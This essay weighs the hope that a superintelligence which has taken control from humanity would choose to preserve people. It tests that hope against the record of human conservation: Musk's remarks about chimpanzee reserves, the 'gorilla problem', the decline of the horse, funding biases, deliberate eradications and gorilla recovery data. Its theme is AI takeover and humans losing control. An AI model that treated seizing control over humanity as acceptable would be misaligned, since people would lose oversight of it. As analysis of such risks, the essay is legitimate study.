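# What human conservation of other species suggests about whether a dominant AI would preserve humanity

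## The hope that AI would preserve humanity, and why conservation tests it

Conservation is the deliberate protection of wild species and their habitats. Kings practised a form of it to preserve their hunting, and since the late nineteenth century governments have developed it into a worldwide system of parks, laws and treaties. Mountain gorillas, humpback whales and bald eagles survive today partly because people who could have wiped them out decided to protect them.

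Some people who think about artificial intelligence take comfort from conservation. They expect AI systems to become superintelligent, meaning better than humans at nearly every mental task, and they doubt that humanity could then overrule such a system or defend itself against one. Gorillas are in roughly that position with humans. Since humans preserve gorillas, the argument goes, a superintelligence might preserve humans. Conservation can test this argument because it is the largest body of evidence about what happens when a much more capable species tries to preserve less capable ones.

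### Musk's apes

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has brought the hope that AI would preserve humanity to a wide audience, and his version of it has changed over the years. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports that in July 2023 Musk argued that the safest AI would be a maximally curious one. He said that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined would probably be less interesting than humanity.

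In February 2026, Musk said on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by the Stripe cofounder John Collison, that an AI whose mission was to understand the universe would want to see where humanity goes next. Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing him with Collison, pointed out that humans are also trying to understand the universe, but they are not expanding the range of the chimpanzee. Musk replied that chimpanzees do have protected zones, and that humans could wipe out the species but "we've chosen not to do so". Patel asked whether that was the best humans could look forward to. Musk said he hoped for more and cited Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in great comfort alongside machines far more intelligent than they are.

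Patel also doubted that humans are the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the matter available. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would free up only enough material for a trivial number of extra robots or solar cells, and would destroy the information that humanity carries. On this argument, an AI would gain something from our existence and give up almost nothing to preserve it. Musk spoke in terms of probabilities, and he did not expect people to stay in charge. According to the Chinese financial journalist 赵, in *马斯克最新访谈*, he told The Economist in July 2026 that humans are unlikely to be in control ten years from now, and he did not withdraw his earlier estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI ends humanity when the interviewer raised it.

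Eight years earlier, Musk had used the same animals as a warning. In a 2018 television interview, published as Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that when one primate became much smarter than the others, it "pushed all the other ones into a very small habitat". He added that few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain, and that even their jungles are so tightly bounded that they resemble big cages. He called this "one possible outcome for us". The two statements are compatible, since the protected zones he mentioned in 2026 are largely the same places as the small habitats he described in 2018.

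Musk gave a later version in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson that aired in October 2026, predicting that a superintelligence would have little interest in ruling people. According to *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, he likened this to the way people generally leave the chimpanzees in a forest alone. *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), from another Chinese site, 虎嗅网, summarised the comparison as one with chimpanzees in a nature reserve, which people watch from a distance. These comparisons suggest quite different prospects for humanity, because people choose to fund a reserve and keep loggers out, while a forest they ignore is safe only until someone wants the timber.

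In another interview, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), Musk gave a more practical reason for keeping people around. He said humans make a good backup for civilisation because they have already shown that they can last on Earth, while digital superintelligence has yet to prove itself reliable. But he also guessed that aliens have not made contact because they find us too primitive, like travellers who see chimpanzees on an island and sail on. That guess is hard to reconcile with the claim that a far superior mind would find humanity fascinating.

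### From apes to people, step by step

Musk leaves most of the reasoning unstated. Written out, it goes something like this:

1. People had the power to exterminate many species and chose to preserve some of them.
2. That choice had certain results: so many animals survived, for so long, in such and such conditions.
3. A superintelligence would stand to humanity roughly as humanity stands to those species.
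4. So humanity should expect roughly those results.

Musk's remark about protected zones states the first step of the argument, then skips to an optimistic version of the last. The second step rests on the documented record, and anyone who wants to draw the conclusion has to accept what that record contains. The third step is the analogy itself, which both optimistic and pessimistic critics have attacked.

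Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the pessimistic reading its usual name, the "gorilla problem". Gorillas are stronger than people but live at people's mercy, and people could come to live at the mercy of machines in the same way. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a newsletter essay, replies that natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas and tends to produce selfish, aggressive creatures. It argues that domestication is a better comparison for AI. Developers, customers and regulators select against aggression when they decide which systems get built and released, much as breeders do when they decide which dogs have puppies. The essay concedes that breeders never completely removed wolf traits from dogs.

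If the essay is right, the gorilla comparison is less frightening but no longer reassuring. An AI that did not inherit the human appetite for land and meat would not inherit the human fondness for gorillas either, unless its makers managed to train something like that fondness into it.

### Three questions in one

"Would an AI preserve us?" bundles together three questions: whether the AI would choose to preserve humanity, whether the choice would last, and what life under it would be like. For people to be alive and well a few centuries after losing control, all three answers have to come out right. In symbols, the chance of a good outcome is

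P(chooses) × P(lasts, given that it chooses) × P(life is good, given both).

Even a confident yes to the first question can therefore leave lasting protection unlikely. Suppose a preserver, the stronger party that decides whether to keep a weaker species, is certain to begin protecting it, but in each later year there is a 1% chance (the hazard rate) that it weakens or ends the protection. The protection then has about a 37% chance of lasting a century intact (0.99^100) and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. The 1% is invented, and real hazard rates need not stay constant, but the calculation shows why it matters that governments sometimes shrink or abolish their parks.

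Conservation is better evidence on some of the three questions than on others. It is weak evidence on the first, because every conservation case begins after somebody has already answered yes. The record of conservation leaves out Steller's sea cow, a giant relative of the manatee. Europeans first described it in 1741, and hunters had wiped it out by about 1768 without anyone ever deciding whether the species should exist. North America's passenger pigeons numbered in the billions in the early nineteenth century, and the last one died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914. Using gorillas to judge how kind stronger species are in general would overestimate that kindness, because it leaves out the species that were not saved.

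Looking only at the species people protected creates selection bias. One can reduce it by including the species people ignored or destroyed, and asking what share of all species people tried to protect. That share would still reflect human motives, and an AI's motives will depend on how its makers trained it. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares have debated whether a small amount of care in an AI would be enough to save us.

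The second and third questions concern what happens after a preserver has chosen which species to protect, so chosen species are the right sample to study. Some bias remains, and it probably makes the preserver look better, because people protect the animals they like best, such as gorillas and eagles, and keep the fullest records on them.

### A short history of conservation

The oldest large reserves were set aside for hunting. Around 1079 William the Conqueror made the New Forest in southern England a royal hunting ground, and forest law punished commoners who took the king's deer or cut the greenery that sheltered the deer. The rulers of Poland and later of Russia also kept Białowieża Forest for hunting, and it became one of the last refuges of the European bison.

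National parks began in 1872, when the US Congress created Yellowstone as a pleasure ground for the public because of its geysers and canyons. Congress did not pass a law with real penalties for killing the park's animals until 1894. Australia followed in 1879 with what is now Royal National Park, near Sydney, and Canada in 1885 with the reserve that became Banff. In 1925 Belgium founded Albert National Park in its Congo colony, this time largely to protect an animal, the mountain gorilla. These parks are all protected areas, meaning land or water that the law sets aside for the long-term conservation of nature.

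During the twentieth century governments also began to protect species wherever they lived. The United States and Britain, acting for Canada, signed a treaty on migratory birds in 1916, and Congress outlawed the killing of bald eagles in 1940. The whaling convention of 1946 openly aimed to maintain whale stocks so that the industry could keep hunting them, but the commission it created voted in 1982 to halt commercial whaling. In 1973 Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, and governments signed CITES, the treaty that restricts international trade in threatened wildlife. Under both, a species gains protection when officials list it, which means adding it to a legal register. Removing it from the register is called delisting.

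The preamble to the Endangered Species Act lists Congress's reasons for preserving species, including their aesthetic, educational and scientific value. Musk hopes a curious AI would see similar value in humans.

The system is now very large. In August 2026 the official database, Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*, recorded 18.45% of the world's land and inland waters and 10.03% of its sea as protected or conserved. Protected areas in the strict sense covered 17.36% of land and inland waters and 9.81% of the sea. The rest consists of places, such as some community lands, that are managed in ways that conserve nature, even where that is not the main purpose. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, or IUCN (2024), put the 2024 figures at 17.6% of land and 8.4% of sea.

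In December 2022, governments agreed to conserve 30% of land and sea by 2030 (Down To Earth, *Nearly 10% of global ocean now protected, 2% increase since 2024*). More than 50 countries and territories already report reaching that share of their own land, but existing commitments would raise the conserved share of the sea to only about 12%, according to Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026). The shortfall is greatest on the high seas, which lie beyond any country's jurisdiction and cover over 60% of the ocean's surface. IUCN puts the protected share there at 1.66%, though a treaty that came into force in January 2026 is meant to raise it. When countries met in Armenia in October 2026 to assess progress on their wider biodiversity targets, a global review found the world off track (Global Issues, *COP17*, 2026).

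All these percentages measure area that governments have declared. They leave open how well anyone guards it.

### Species and individuals

Conservation can preserve a species without protecting each animal in it. Forest law protected the king's deer as a population so that he could kill them one at a time, and it succeeded if there were deer again the next year. A species is a lineage of animals that breed with one another, and it outlives each of its members as long as enough of them reproduce.

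Most modern conservation still focuses on the lineage, though with kinder motives. The IUCN's Red List, the standard register of extinction risk, sorts species by the size of their population, how fast it is falling and how large an area it covers. The categories don't take into account how the animals live or die. The Endangered Species Act forbids people to kill or capture a listed animal without a permit, but its purpose is to protect the species, so the ban ends when the population recovers and officials delist it. Conservationists also kill animals of one species to save another. In New Zealand, they trap and poison introduced stoats to save the kiwi. Concern for individual animals belongs to a separate tradition, animal welfare, which has its own laws and often its own campaigners.

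People who hope that an AI will preserve humanity are usually thinking of themselves, their children and everyone else now alive. Musk's argument from curiosity supports only a weaker hope. If an AI values humanity for the information it carries or, in 虎嗅网's summary of his view, as a valuable specimen of evolution, it needs only enough people to keep the species going. By the Red List's criteria that need not be many, since a species with a few thousand adults can stay out of the threatened categories if its numbers have held steady for three generations and its range is not too small. Even if humanity fell from eight billion people to five thousand, it could in time meet that standard.

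## Which species people protect and how much they spend

The tsars kept bison in Białowieża because they liked to hunt them. Most people who donate to gorilla conservation will never see a gorilla and have no use for one. Both groups helped to preserve a species, but their reasons matter because whoever protects a species may well stop once their reason no longer applies.

### Reasons for keeping a species

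Wealthy landowners imported mute swans from Europe to North America in the late nineteenth century to decorate their ponds. Five escaped on Maryland's Eastern Shore in 1962, and by 1999 the state had about 4,000. The swans ate the underwater grasses that native waterfowl, fish and crabs depend on, so Maryland wanted to cull them. A federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the law on migratory birds covered them, but in 2004 Congress excluded non-native species, and state employees then killed most of the flock. The officials in charge cared more about the grasses than about the swans' beauty or the many objections to the cull.

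Likeness to humans is a steadier motive for protecting a species, but it weakens quickly as the species becomes less closely related to us. In 1997 the British government stopped licensing experiments on great apes because it judged that their minds and behaviour made it wrong to treat them as expendable. It continued to license experiments on macaques, which are also intelligent primates but more distant relatives.

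When protection succeeds, a species stops being rare, and people lose that reason to protect it. Cormorants were scarce in much of continental Europe by the 1960s, after generations of fishermen had shot them and raided their colonies. In 1979 European governments put the continental subspecies on a list of birds that needed special protection. Its numbers grew so much that they took it off the list in 1997. By then fish farmers considered it a plague, and in many years since, France has authorised the shooting of tens of thousands.

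People don't always protect rare species. When biologists captured the last wild California condors in the 1980s to breed them, they treated the birds for parasites, including a louse that, as far as anyone knew, lived only on condors. The louse seems to have died out as a result. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an example of a wider practice, in which conservationists rid endangered animals of parasites that can live nowhere else.

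In southern Madagascar, ancestral custom forbids the Tandroy and Mahafaly peoples to eat radiated tortoises. Many still follow this taboo, and the tortoises long remained common there. But migrants and traders from other parts of the island don't share it, and they have collected the tortoises for meat and for the foreign pet trade. In April 2018 the authorities found about 10,000 of them in one house near the city of Toliara.

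Scientific interest has kept some animals alive and killed others. In 1892 museum collectors found a handful of northern elephant seals, a species many naturalists thought extinct, on Mexico's Guadalupe Island. They killed seven for the Smithsonian. The New York Blood Center used chimpanzees in Liberia for hepatitis research from the 1970s and moved them to river islands after the research ended. The islands had too little food for them, so the centre paid for their upkeep until 2015. About sixty chimpanzees survived because local caretakers kept looking after them and the Humane Society of the United States raised money for their care. In 2017 the centre agreed to contribute $6 million.

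People appeal to duty when they have no other motive to protect a species. Kaebnick and colleagues, a group that includes ethicists, ecologists and geneticists, asked what could justify deliberately wiping out a species. One of their cases involved rats and mice that people introduced to islands, where the rodents threaten endangered birds. A gene drive, a genetic change designed to pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring, could make a population produce only one sex and so die out, more humanely than poison would. Hardly anyone likes rats, yet neither the group nor any other commentator they knew of would accept the method if it carried more than a negligible risk of ending the species worldwide. Here people apply the duty to an unpopular animal, though so far only in a discussion among specialists, and nobody seems to have felt a comparable duty to the condor louse.

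### The horse

Usefulness is probably the oldest motive for keeping an animal, and the American horse shows what can happen when an animal is no longer needed. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001). By 1960 fewer than 3 million remained. Over roughly the same period, the share of farm power supplied by tractors rose from 11% to 97%.

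Horses disappeared from the cities even faster. The number of non-farm horses fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. Chicago had 46,662 horse-drawn vehicles in 1916, but Chicago Public Library's *Horses Go Out of Business* counts only 329 in 1950. Longtime residents remembered these as belonging to scavengers looking for rags and scrap metal.

Horses were expensive because they ate whether or not they worked. A mature farm horse needed the crop from about three acres each year. In 1915 Americans used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules, but by 1960 they used only 5 million. Farmers used the rest to grow food and fibre for people, and most of the horses' pasture went to cattle. A farmer who replaced a team with a tractor saved on labour and got land back.

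Much of the decline happened because farmers bred fewer horses. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper item from the 1920s, reported that only about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918, and that 43% of farm horses were at least ten years old. Slaughter became more important later. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reported that the number of animals federally inspected plants killed for animal food equaled 6% of the number that left American farms in 1940 and 49% in 1956. Most of the meat was fed to dogs and cats.

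The horses still working in the 1950s were mainly on farms where a tractor didn't pay, such as small cotton and tobacco farms in the South. Csorba found that about a third of American farms used a horse or mule for at least one day of farm work in 1956, and two-thirds of those used them for fewer than ten days that year.

The remaining horses survived because people enjoyed them. Olmstead and Rhode cite a government survey that counted 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, almost all kept for recreation. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* put the number of horses at 6.65 million in 2023, with racing, competition and recreational riding as the main parts of the industry. The counts aren't strictly comparable, but the 2023 figure is about a quarter of the 1918 peak. Some horses still work on ranches and pull buggies for the Amish.

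People favoured the animals they enjoyed. Breeders registered about 2,000 Thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 a year by the late 1980s, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024). The foundation contrasts this growth with the fate of donkeys and mules, which people had valued mainly for their work. Keeping horses for enjoyment also depends on money. Registrations across eleven breeds fell from about 277,000 in 2001 to 105,000 in 2019, a drop that the foundation links to the 2008 recession. By 2022 they had recovered only to 124,000. In the foundation's survey, a third of horse owners had household incomes of $150,000 or more, compared with 19% of all households.

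The horse was never close to extinction, and it had an advantage over most animals because people already loved it when they stopped needing its labor. People kept millions of horses out of affection, but far fewer than they had kept for work.

### How conservation money is divided

Donors and governments also favour some wild animals over others. The largest analysis, *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (Guénard, Hughes and colleagues, 2025), covers nearly 14,600 species conservation projects over 25 years, beginning in 1992. The projects received a total of $1.93 billion from 37 governments and non-governmental organisations, or about $77 million a year.

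Vertebrates received over 80% of the money, and birds and mammals received 85% of that. Amphibians make up about a quarter of all threatened vertebrate species but received less than 3%, according to Faunalytics' summary of the study, *You Win Some, You Lose Many*. Plants and insects received 6% each, and fungi and algae received almost nothing. Among mammals, funders favoured primates, big cats and elephants over bats and rodents.

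Just 47 species received nearly 40% of the money for projects that each focused on a single species. The seven species of marine turtle received 87% of all funding for reptiles, although more than a thousand other reptile species, mostly lizards and snakes, are threatened.

Extinction risk explains little of how much people spend on a species. *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025), from the University of Hong Kong, reports that almost 94% of threatened species received nothing, while nearly a third of the money went to species that are not threatened. More than 500 projects concerned popular animals such as grey wolves and brown bears, which the Red List classes as "least concern", its safest category. Some of that spending is easier to defend than it looks, because an animal can be common worldwide but scarce in the country that pays to protect it. Italy, for example, has only a few dozen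 Apennine brown bears.

US agencies assign priority ranks to the species on the endangered list. But a study by Bellon, described in *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions*, found that a species' popularity on the internet affected its federal funding more than its rank did.

One could object that large animals cost more to protect. A herd of elephants needs far more land than a colony of snails, and protecting that land may also benefit snails that live there. The data also cover only documented projects aimed at particular species, mostly by large funders. Butler Nature's *The bias in saving nature* (2025) points out that this leaves out many local efforts and much of the work that protects whole habitats. A frog in a well-run national park may therefore be safe even if the data show no spending on its species.

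Evidence on habitats still gives an impression of neglect. *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* (2024) used the Red List and other global databases to look for any suitable action, including protected areas. It found that protected areas covered too little of the habitat of 91% of threatened species. For 58% of threatened land species, conservation measures were notably insufficient or absent. The researchers couldn't tell how many of these species had been neglected and how many had received unrecorded help. Even so, many of the kinds of animal that receive little money also seem to lack protected habitat.

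### Species that people try to eradicate

People also spend money on killing a few species. Between 1888 and 1909 Tasmania's government paid bounties on more than 2,000 thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for killing sheep. The government gave the species full legal protection in July 1936, and the last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo that September.

The New World screwworm, a fly, is the leading candidate for deliberate extinction today. The female lays her eggs in a wound or in the navel of a newborn animal, and the larvae eat the living flesh around them. An untreated animal can die within a week or two.

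Since the 1950s the United States has fought the screwworm by breeding the flies in a factory, sterilising them with radiation and releasing them from aircraft in enormous numbers. A wild female usually mates only once, so if her mate is sterile she leaves no offspring. If enough females mate with sterile males for long enough, the population collapses. The method cleared most of the United States by 1966 and Texas by 1982, and then Mexico and most of Central America. To keep the fly out, the United States and Panama continued releasing sterile flies along a barrier in eastern Panama, and the United States paid 90% of the cost.

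The barrier failed in 2023. The screwworm reached southern Mexico the next year and Texas in June 2026, and by 10 August the authorities had confirmed 45 cases in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026). The factory in Panama produces about 100 million flies a week, and the US Department of Agriculture is building one in Texas that it expects to produce 300 million a week by late 2028.

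This effort only holds the fly back, because it still lives across most of South America. Genetic engineering may make it possible to eradicate it completely. Researchers have bred a strain whose female larvae mature only if they receive the antibiotic tetracycline. If males of this strain were released without being sterilised, they would pass the trait on and their daughters would die. Most of Kaebnick and colleagues' group found the case for extinction compelling. Screwworms cause great suffering to livestock, wild animals and sometimes people, and removing them from North and Central America did no known substantial ecological damage. The main objection was that every species has value in itself, which many philosophers dispute.

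The case for driving a species extinct is arguably stronger for the *Anopheles gambiae* mosquitoes that spread malaria, since the disease kills more than half a million people a year. Gene drives that make females sterile have wiped out caged laboratory populations within 7 to 11 generations, according to *Advances in population-based interventions to control falciparum malaria*. Kaebnick and colleagues still didn't endorse driving the mosquitoes extinct, because bed nets, vaccines and other measures might eliminate the malaria parasite without doing so. They thought the parasite's extinction would be easier to justify.

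This technology does not yet threaten the mosquitoes. According to *Emerging trends in genome editing of wild animals*, a review from February 2026, no genome-edited mosquito was known to have reached a field trial. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's government ordered a research consortium, Target Malaria, to halt its work in the country. A month earlier, according to the consortium's statement *Target Malaria activities suspended in Burkina Faso*, government agencies had approved a release of modified mosquitoes that did not carry a gene drive.

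Hostility on this scale is unusual. Most threatened species lose their habitat to farms, dams and roads that people build for reasons unrelated to the species. They face no organised opposition, and few people debate whether they should exist.

### Spending as a share of world output

The conservation researcher Matthew Clark puts worldwide spending on conservation programmes at $87 billion a year on a conservative count, and as much as $200 billion if more kinds of programme are included (University of Sydney, *Global nature goals at risk as conservation projects quietly fail*, 2025). The UN Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* gives a figure of $220 billion for 2023, on a broad definition.

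UNEP also estimates that the world needs to spend $571 billion a year by 2030, and equates this with 0.5% of world output. That implies output of about $114 trillion a year, which gives these shares:

- $87 billion ÷ $114 trillion ≈ 0.08%
- $200 billion ÷ $114 trillion ≈ 0.18%
- $220 billion ÷ $114 trillion ≈ 0.19%

Clark's estimate of the need is similar, at $540 billion by 2030 and $740 billion by 2050. Depending on which figures one compares, the world spends between a sixth and two-fifths of what these estimates call for. *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage* argues that the world has more than enough resources to save all threatened species but may lack the political and philanthropic will.

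UNEP compares its $220 billion figure with the $7.3 trillion that went into activities that harm nature, more than thirty times as much. Of that total, $4.9 trillion was private finance for sectors such as energy, utilities and basic materials, and few of the investors meant to harm wildlife. Governments spent the other $2.4 trillion on harmful subsidies, mostly for fossil fuels, farming and water use. That was about twelve times what they spent on nature.

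The 0.19% figure overstates how much people care about animals, because much of the spending it counts would continue even if nobody cared about them. Only $82.2 billion of UNEP's total, about 0.07% of world output, was domestic public spending on biodiversity and the protection of landscapes. Another $66.3 billion supported sustainable farming, forestry and fishing, and about $30 billion went on wastewater and pollution. Cities build sewage plants mainly for people, though fish also benefit. Governments also protect forests because they store carbon and hold back floods, and parks because tourists pay to visit them.

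Far less money is aimed at particular species. Guénard and colleagues' data show $77 million a year, or one or two millionths of world output in those years. That share is close to the millionth of an AI's resources discussed in the debate over whether slight kindness could save humanity. The data are incomplete, and the true total is much larger. US federal and state agencies alone report spending over $1 billion a year on listed species, but even $1 billion is only about ten millionths of today's world output.

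The spending figures are also too low because they leave out what people give up. When a government turns a forest into a park, its budget includes the rangers' pay but not the lost income from timber it never sells. Budgets also omit the income that whalers lost when governments halted commercial whaling. Spending on horses would likewise leave out the land they required, which was more than a quarter of America's harvested cropland before the tractor.

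Protected areas cover about 17% of the world's land and inland waters, or roughly 2.3 billion hectares. If each hectare could otherwise earn $50 a year, a figure invented for illustration, the income forgone would be about $115 billion, or another 0.1% of world output. That figure is probably too low for fertile land in the tropics, but it is far too high for much of the rest, because governments have often protected places that nobody wanted to farm. One example is the world's largest national park, in north-eastern Greenland, which is mostly ice.

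## What protection has achieved

Judging what protection has achieved requires estimating what would have happened without it. A species that doubles in number after a government creates a park might have doubled anyway, and one that declines might have died out without the park.

### Estimating what would have happened

One method compares a population before and after protection begins. It can give conservationists too much credit, because they tend to step in when numbers are lowest, and some populations would have recovered anyway as a drought ended or forest grew back on abandoned farms. A stronger version also tracks a similar unprotected population over the same years.

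Simkins, Sutherland and colleagues (2025) point out in *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* that it is difficult to find a similar unprotected population to compare with a protected one, because governments often protect remote land. A forest far from any road would probably still be standing even if it had never become a park. Researchers therefore match each protected site with an unprotected one of similar slope, soil and distance from towns. Matching corrects only for measured differences. It can also make a park look more effective than it is if loggers kept out of the park cut down the comparison forest instead.

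When a species survives in only one place, researchers have nothing to compare it with, so they ask experts how likely it was to die out without help. Nobody can check the answers, and the experts may overrate work that they or their colleagues have done.

*The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer et al., 2024) pooled 186 studies containing 665 trials that compared conservation with doing nothing. In two-thirds of cases, conservation improved matters or at least slowed a decline. Some of the effects were large. ASU News' *Study* (2024) gives the example of two islands off Florida, where loggerhead turtles and least terns immediately nested more successfully when managers controlled predators. Seahorses off New South Wales, however, were scarcer inside marine reserves because octopuses and other predators had multiplied there, according to Good Good Good's *New study*.

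The two-thirds figure counts trials, so it doesn't mean that conservation helps two-thirds of species. A slower decline also counts as a success, even if the population eventually dies out. And the sample probably makes conservation look somewhat more effective than it is, since projects with the money and staff to measure their results are likely to be better run than most, and researchers publish failures less often.

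### Extinctions prevented

*How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* (2021) gives the best-known estimate of how many species conservation has saved. Bolam, Mair and colleagues looked for birds and mammals that had fallen below 250 adults at some point since 1993, still faced threats and were receiving help. After consulting specialists, they listed 39 birds and 21 mammals. Evaluators then estimated, independently and anonymously, how likely each species would have been to die out in the wild by 2020 if all conservation had stopped in 1993. After discussing the results, the evaluators could revise their estimates in private.

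Bolam and colleagues estimated that conservation had prevented the extinction of 21 to 32 bird species and 7 to 16 mammal species since 1993. The lower figures count species whose median estimated probability of extinction without conservation was at least 90%, and the higher figures count those above 50%. Both include nine species that were extinct in the wild at some point during that period. Ten bird and five mammal species also died out in that time, or very probably did, so without conservation there would have been 2.9 to 4.2 times as many extinctions.

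All the evaluators co-wrote the paper, and many worked for conservation organisations, which is a reason to discount their estimates a little. But the rules for choosing candidates bias the estimate downward, because they exclude any species that conservationists helped before it became so rare. Partly for that reason, *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* calls the estimate almost certainly too low.

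"Saved" here means only that the species still existed in 2020. The count includes the vaquita, a small Mexican porpoise, although researchers knew of just six survivors in 2018. Only five of the 16 mammals had stable or growing populations.

In 2019 Noah Greenwald and colleagues at the Center for Biological Diversity, an advocacy group that often sues to enforce the US Endangered Species Act, estimated that the Act had prevented about 291 extinctions since 1973. They assumed that listed species would have had about a two-thirds chance of dying out over a century without protection, and applied that risk to the time species had spent under protection rather than assessing each species individually. Their figure is much larger than Bolam and colleagues' estimate but less secure, because the Act saved fewer species if the true risk was lower.

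Neither estimate shows how often help fails. Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Inevitable fates?* by examining every bird and mammal species known to have fallen below 50 wild individuals since 1950. For 141 of them, enough time had passed to judge the outcome. Some had received direct action, such as rat control, nest boxes or captive breeding. The others had received no help, or only indirect measures such as legal protection and park status.

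| Outcome | Direct action (51 species) | No direct action (90 species) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered to at least 100 animals | 31 (61%) | 2 (2%) |
| Still below 100, some possibly extinct | 14 (27%) | 55 (61%) |
| Extinct | 6 (12%) | 33 (37%) |

Indirect measures, such as laws against shooting a bird, showed no association with recovery when used alone. Such a law doesn't help much if rats are eating the bird's eggs.

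Conservationists chose which species to help and may have chosen the easier cases, and species that vanished quickly left little time for anyone to help them. Both would make help look more effective than it was. Some obscure species in the right-hand column may also be more common than the Red List assumes. To test for this, Smith and colleagues randomly removed from their analysis up to half of the unaided species that the Red List classes as critically endangered because of their tiny populations. Direct action was still strongly associated with recovery. The gap between 61% and 2% is probably too wide for these biases to explain fully.

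The Mauritius kestrel, a small falcon, was down to four wild birds in 1974. Five years later the environmentalist Norman Myers suggested that conservationists might abandon it to its "all-but inevitable fate" and spend the money on species with better prospects. They persisted, and by the late 1990s there were between 350 and 500 kestrels, though by 2021 the number had fallen below 250. The Lord Howe woodhen, which lives on one Australian island, did better. Its population grew from about 23 in the late 1970s to 1,638 in 2024, as people bred the birds in captivity and rid the island of pigs, cats and finally rodents.

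### The mountain gorilla

Mountain gorillas live in two populations, one in the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet, and the other in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports that fewer than 620 remained in the 1980s. The last full count found 1,063 gorillas, including 604 in the Virungas, according to Virunga National Park's *A recent survey shows continued growth among the world’s last remaining population*. A Ugandan official says in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) that early results from a new census show further growth.

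The 1981 census found 254 mountain gorillas in the Virungas, and by the end of 2008 field staff were watching 339 there every day. Guschanski warns in *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild* that counts of these gorillas may be inaccurate, but miscounting can't explain the whole increase.

Those 339 were habituated, meaning that years of harmless contact had taught them to behave normally around people. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) compared them with their unhabituated neighbours. All the gorillas benefited from ranger patrols, which confiscated more than 1,500 snares a year. Poachers set these for antelope, but they also catch gorillas. The habituated groups also received what the paper calls "extreme" conservation. A separate team guarded each group throughout the day, and vets treated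 animals whose injuries or illnesses looked life-threatening. The vets treated 42 cases of snare wounds, and all but one of the gorillas survived. Of 42 gorillas treated for respiratory disease, 36 recovered.

Between 1967 and 2008, the habituated gorillas increased by 4.1% a year and the unhabituated gorillas declined by 0.7% a year, after adjusting for animals that moved between the two sets of groups and for groups that became habituated during that period. Over 41 years, those rates would turn 100 habituated gorillas into about 520 and 100 unhabituated gorillas into about 75.

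To estimate how much the vets contributed, Robbins and colleagues recalculated the growth rate as if every treated gorilla had died. It fell from 4.1% to 2.2%, so veterinary care accounts for at most 1.9 of the 4.8 percentage points in the gap, or about 40%. They attributed most of the rest to protection from poachers, because food supply, group size and chance explained little. Nobody assigned gorillas to the two kinds of care at random, so this was not a controlled experiment, but later figures are consistent with the result. *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas* reports that the Virunga population grew by 3 to 4% a year between 2003 and 2016, with almost all of the growth coming from habituated groups.

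Guarding animals this closely takes a lot of people. The Virunga parks had more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over twenty times the global average. Across 450 square kilometres, that is at least 225 people for about 400 gorillas, or more than one for every two animals. The cost per gorilla is harder to estimate, because the same patrols protect everything else in the forest.

Tourists pay for much of this protection. Nearly 20,000 people visited habituated gorilla groups in Rwanda in 2008, which brought its park service about $8 million. That is about $20,000 for each gorilla in the Virungas, including those in the other two countries, and few threatened species could bring in nearly as much. Non-governmental organisations pay for much of the rest, and their money matters most during wars. Uganda also gives nearby communities a share of its tourism revenue, and the official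 who spoke to Xinhua said this had made people less likely to see gorillas as a threat.

### Wildlife as a whole

In December 2026 the Red List included 50,633 threatened species, up from 40,084 in 2021, according to *Alarmantni podaci na Crvenoj listi* (2026). The rise looks worse than it is because experts keep assessing more species. About 28% of assessed species are threatened, the same share Simkins and colleagues cite for an earlier edition.

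The trend is clearer among species that experts have assessed more than once. Simkins and colleagues counted the amphibians, birds and mammals whose risk category had changed since 1980, excluding changes due to better data. They found that 1,220 species had moved closer to extinction and 201 had moved further away. Twenty-five species went from "least concern" to "critically endangered", and none went the other way. Assessors credited conservation for 71% of the improvements among birds and mammals. News outlets still report recoveries, as Euronews did in *How sei whales and Arabian oryx came back from the brink* (2026), but more than half of all bird species are in decline, according to IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025).

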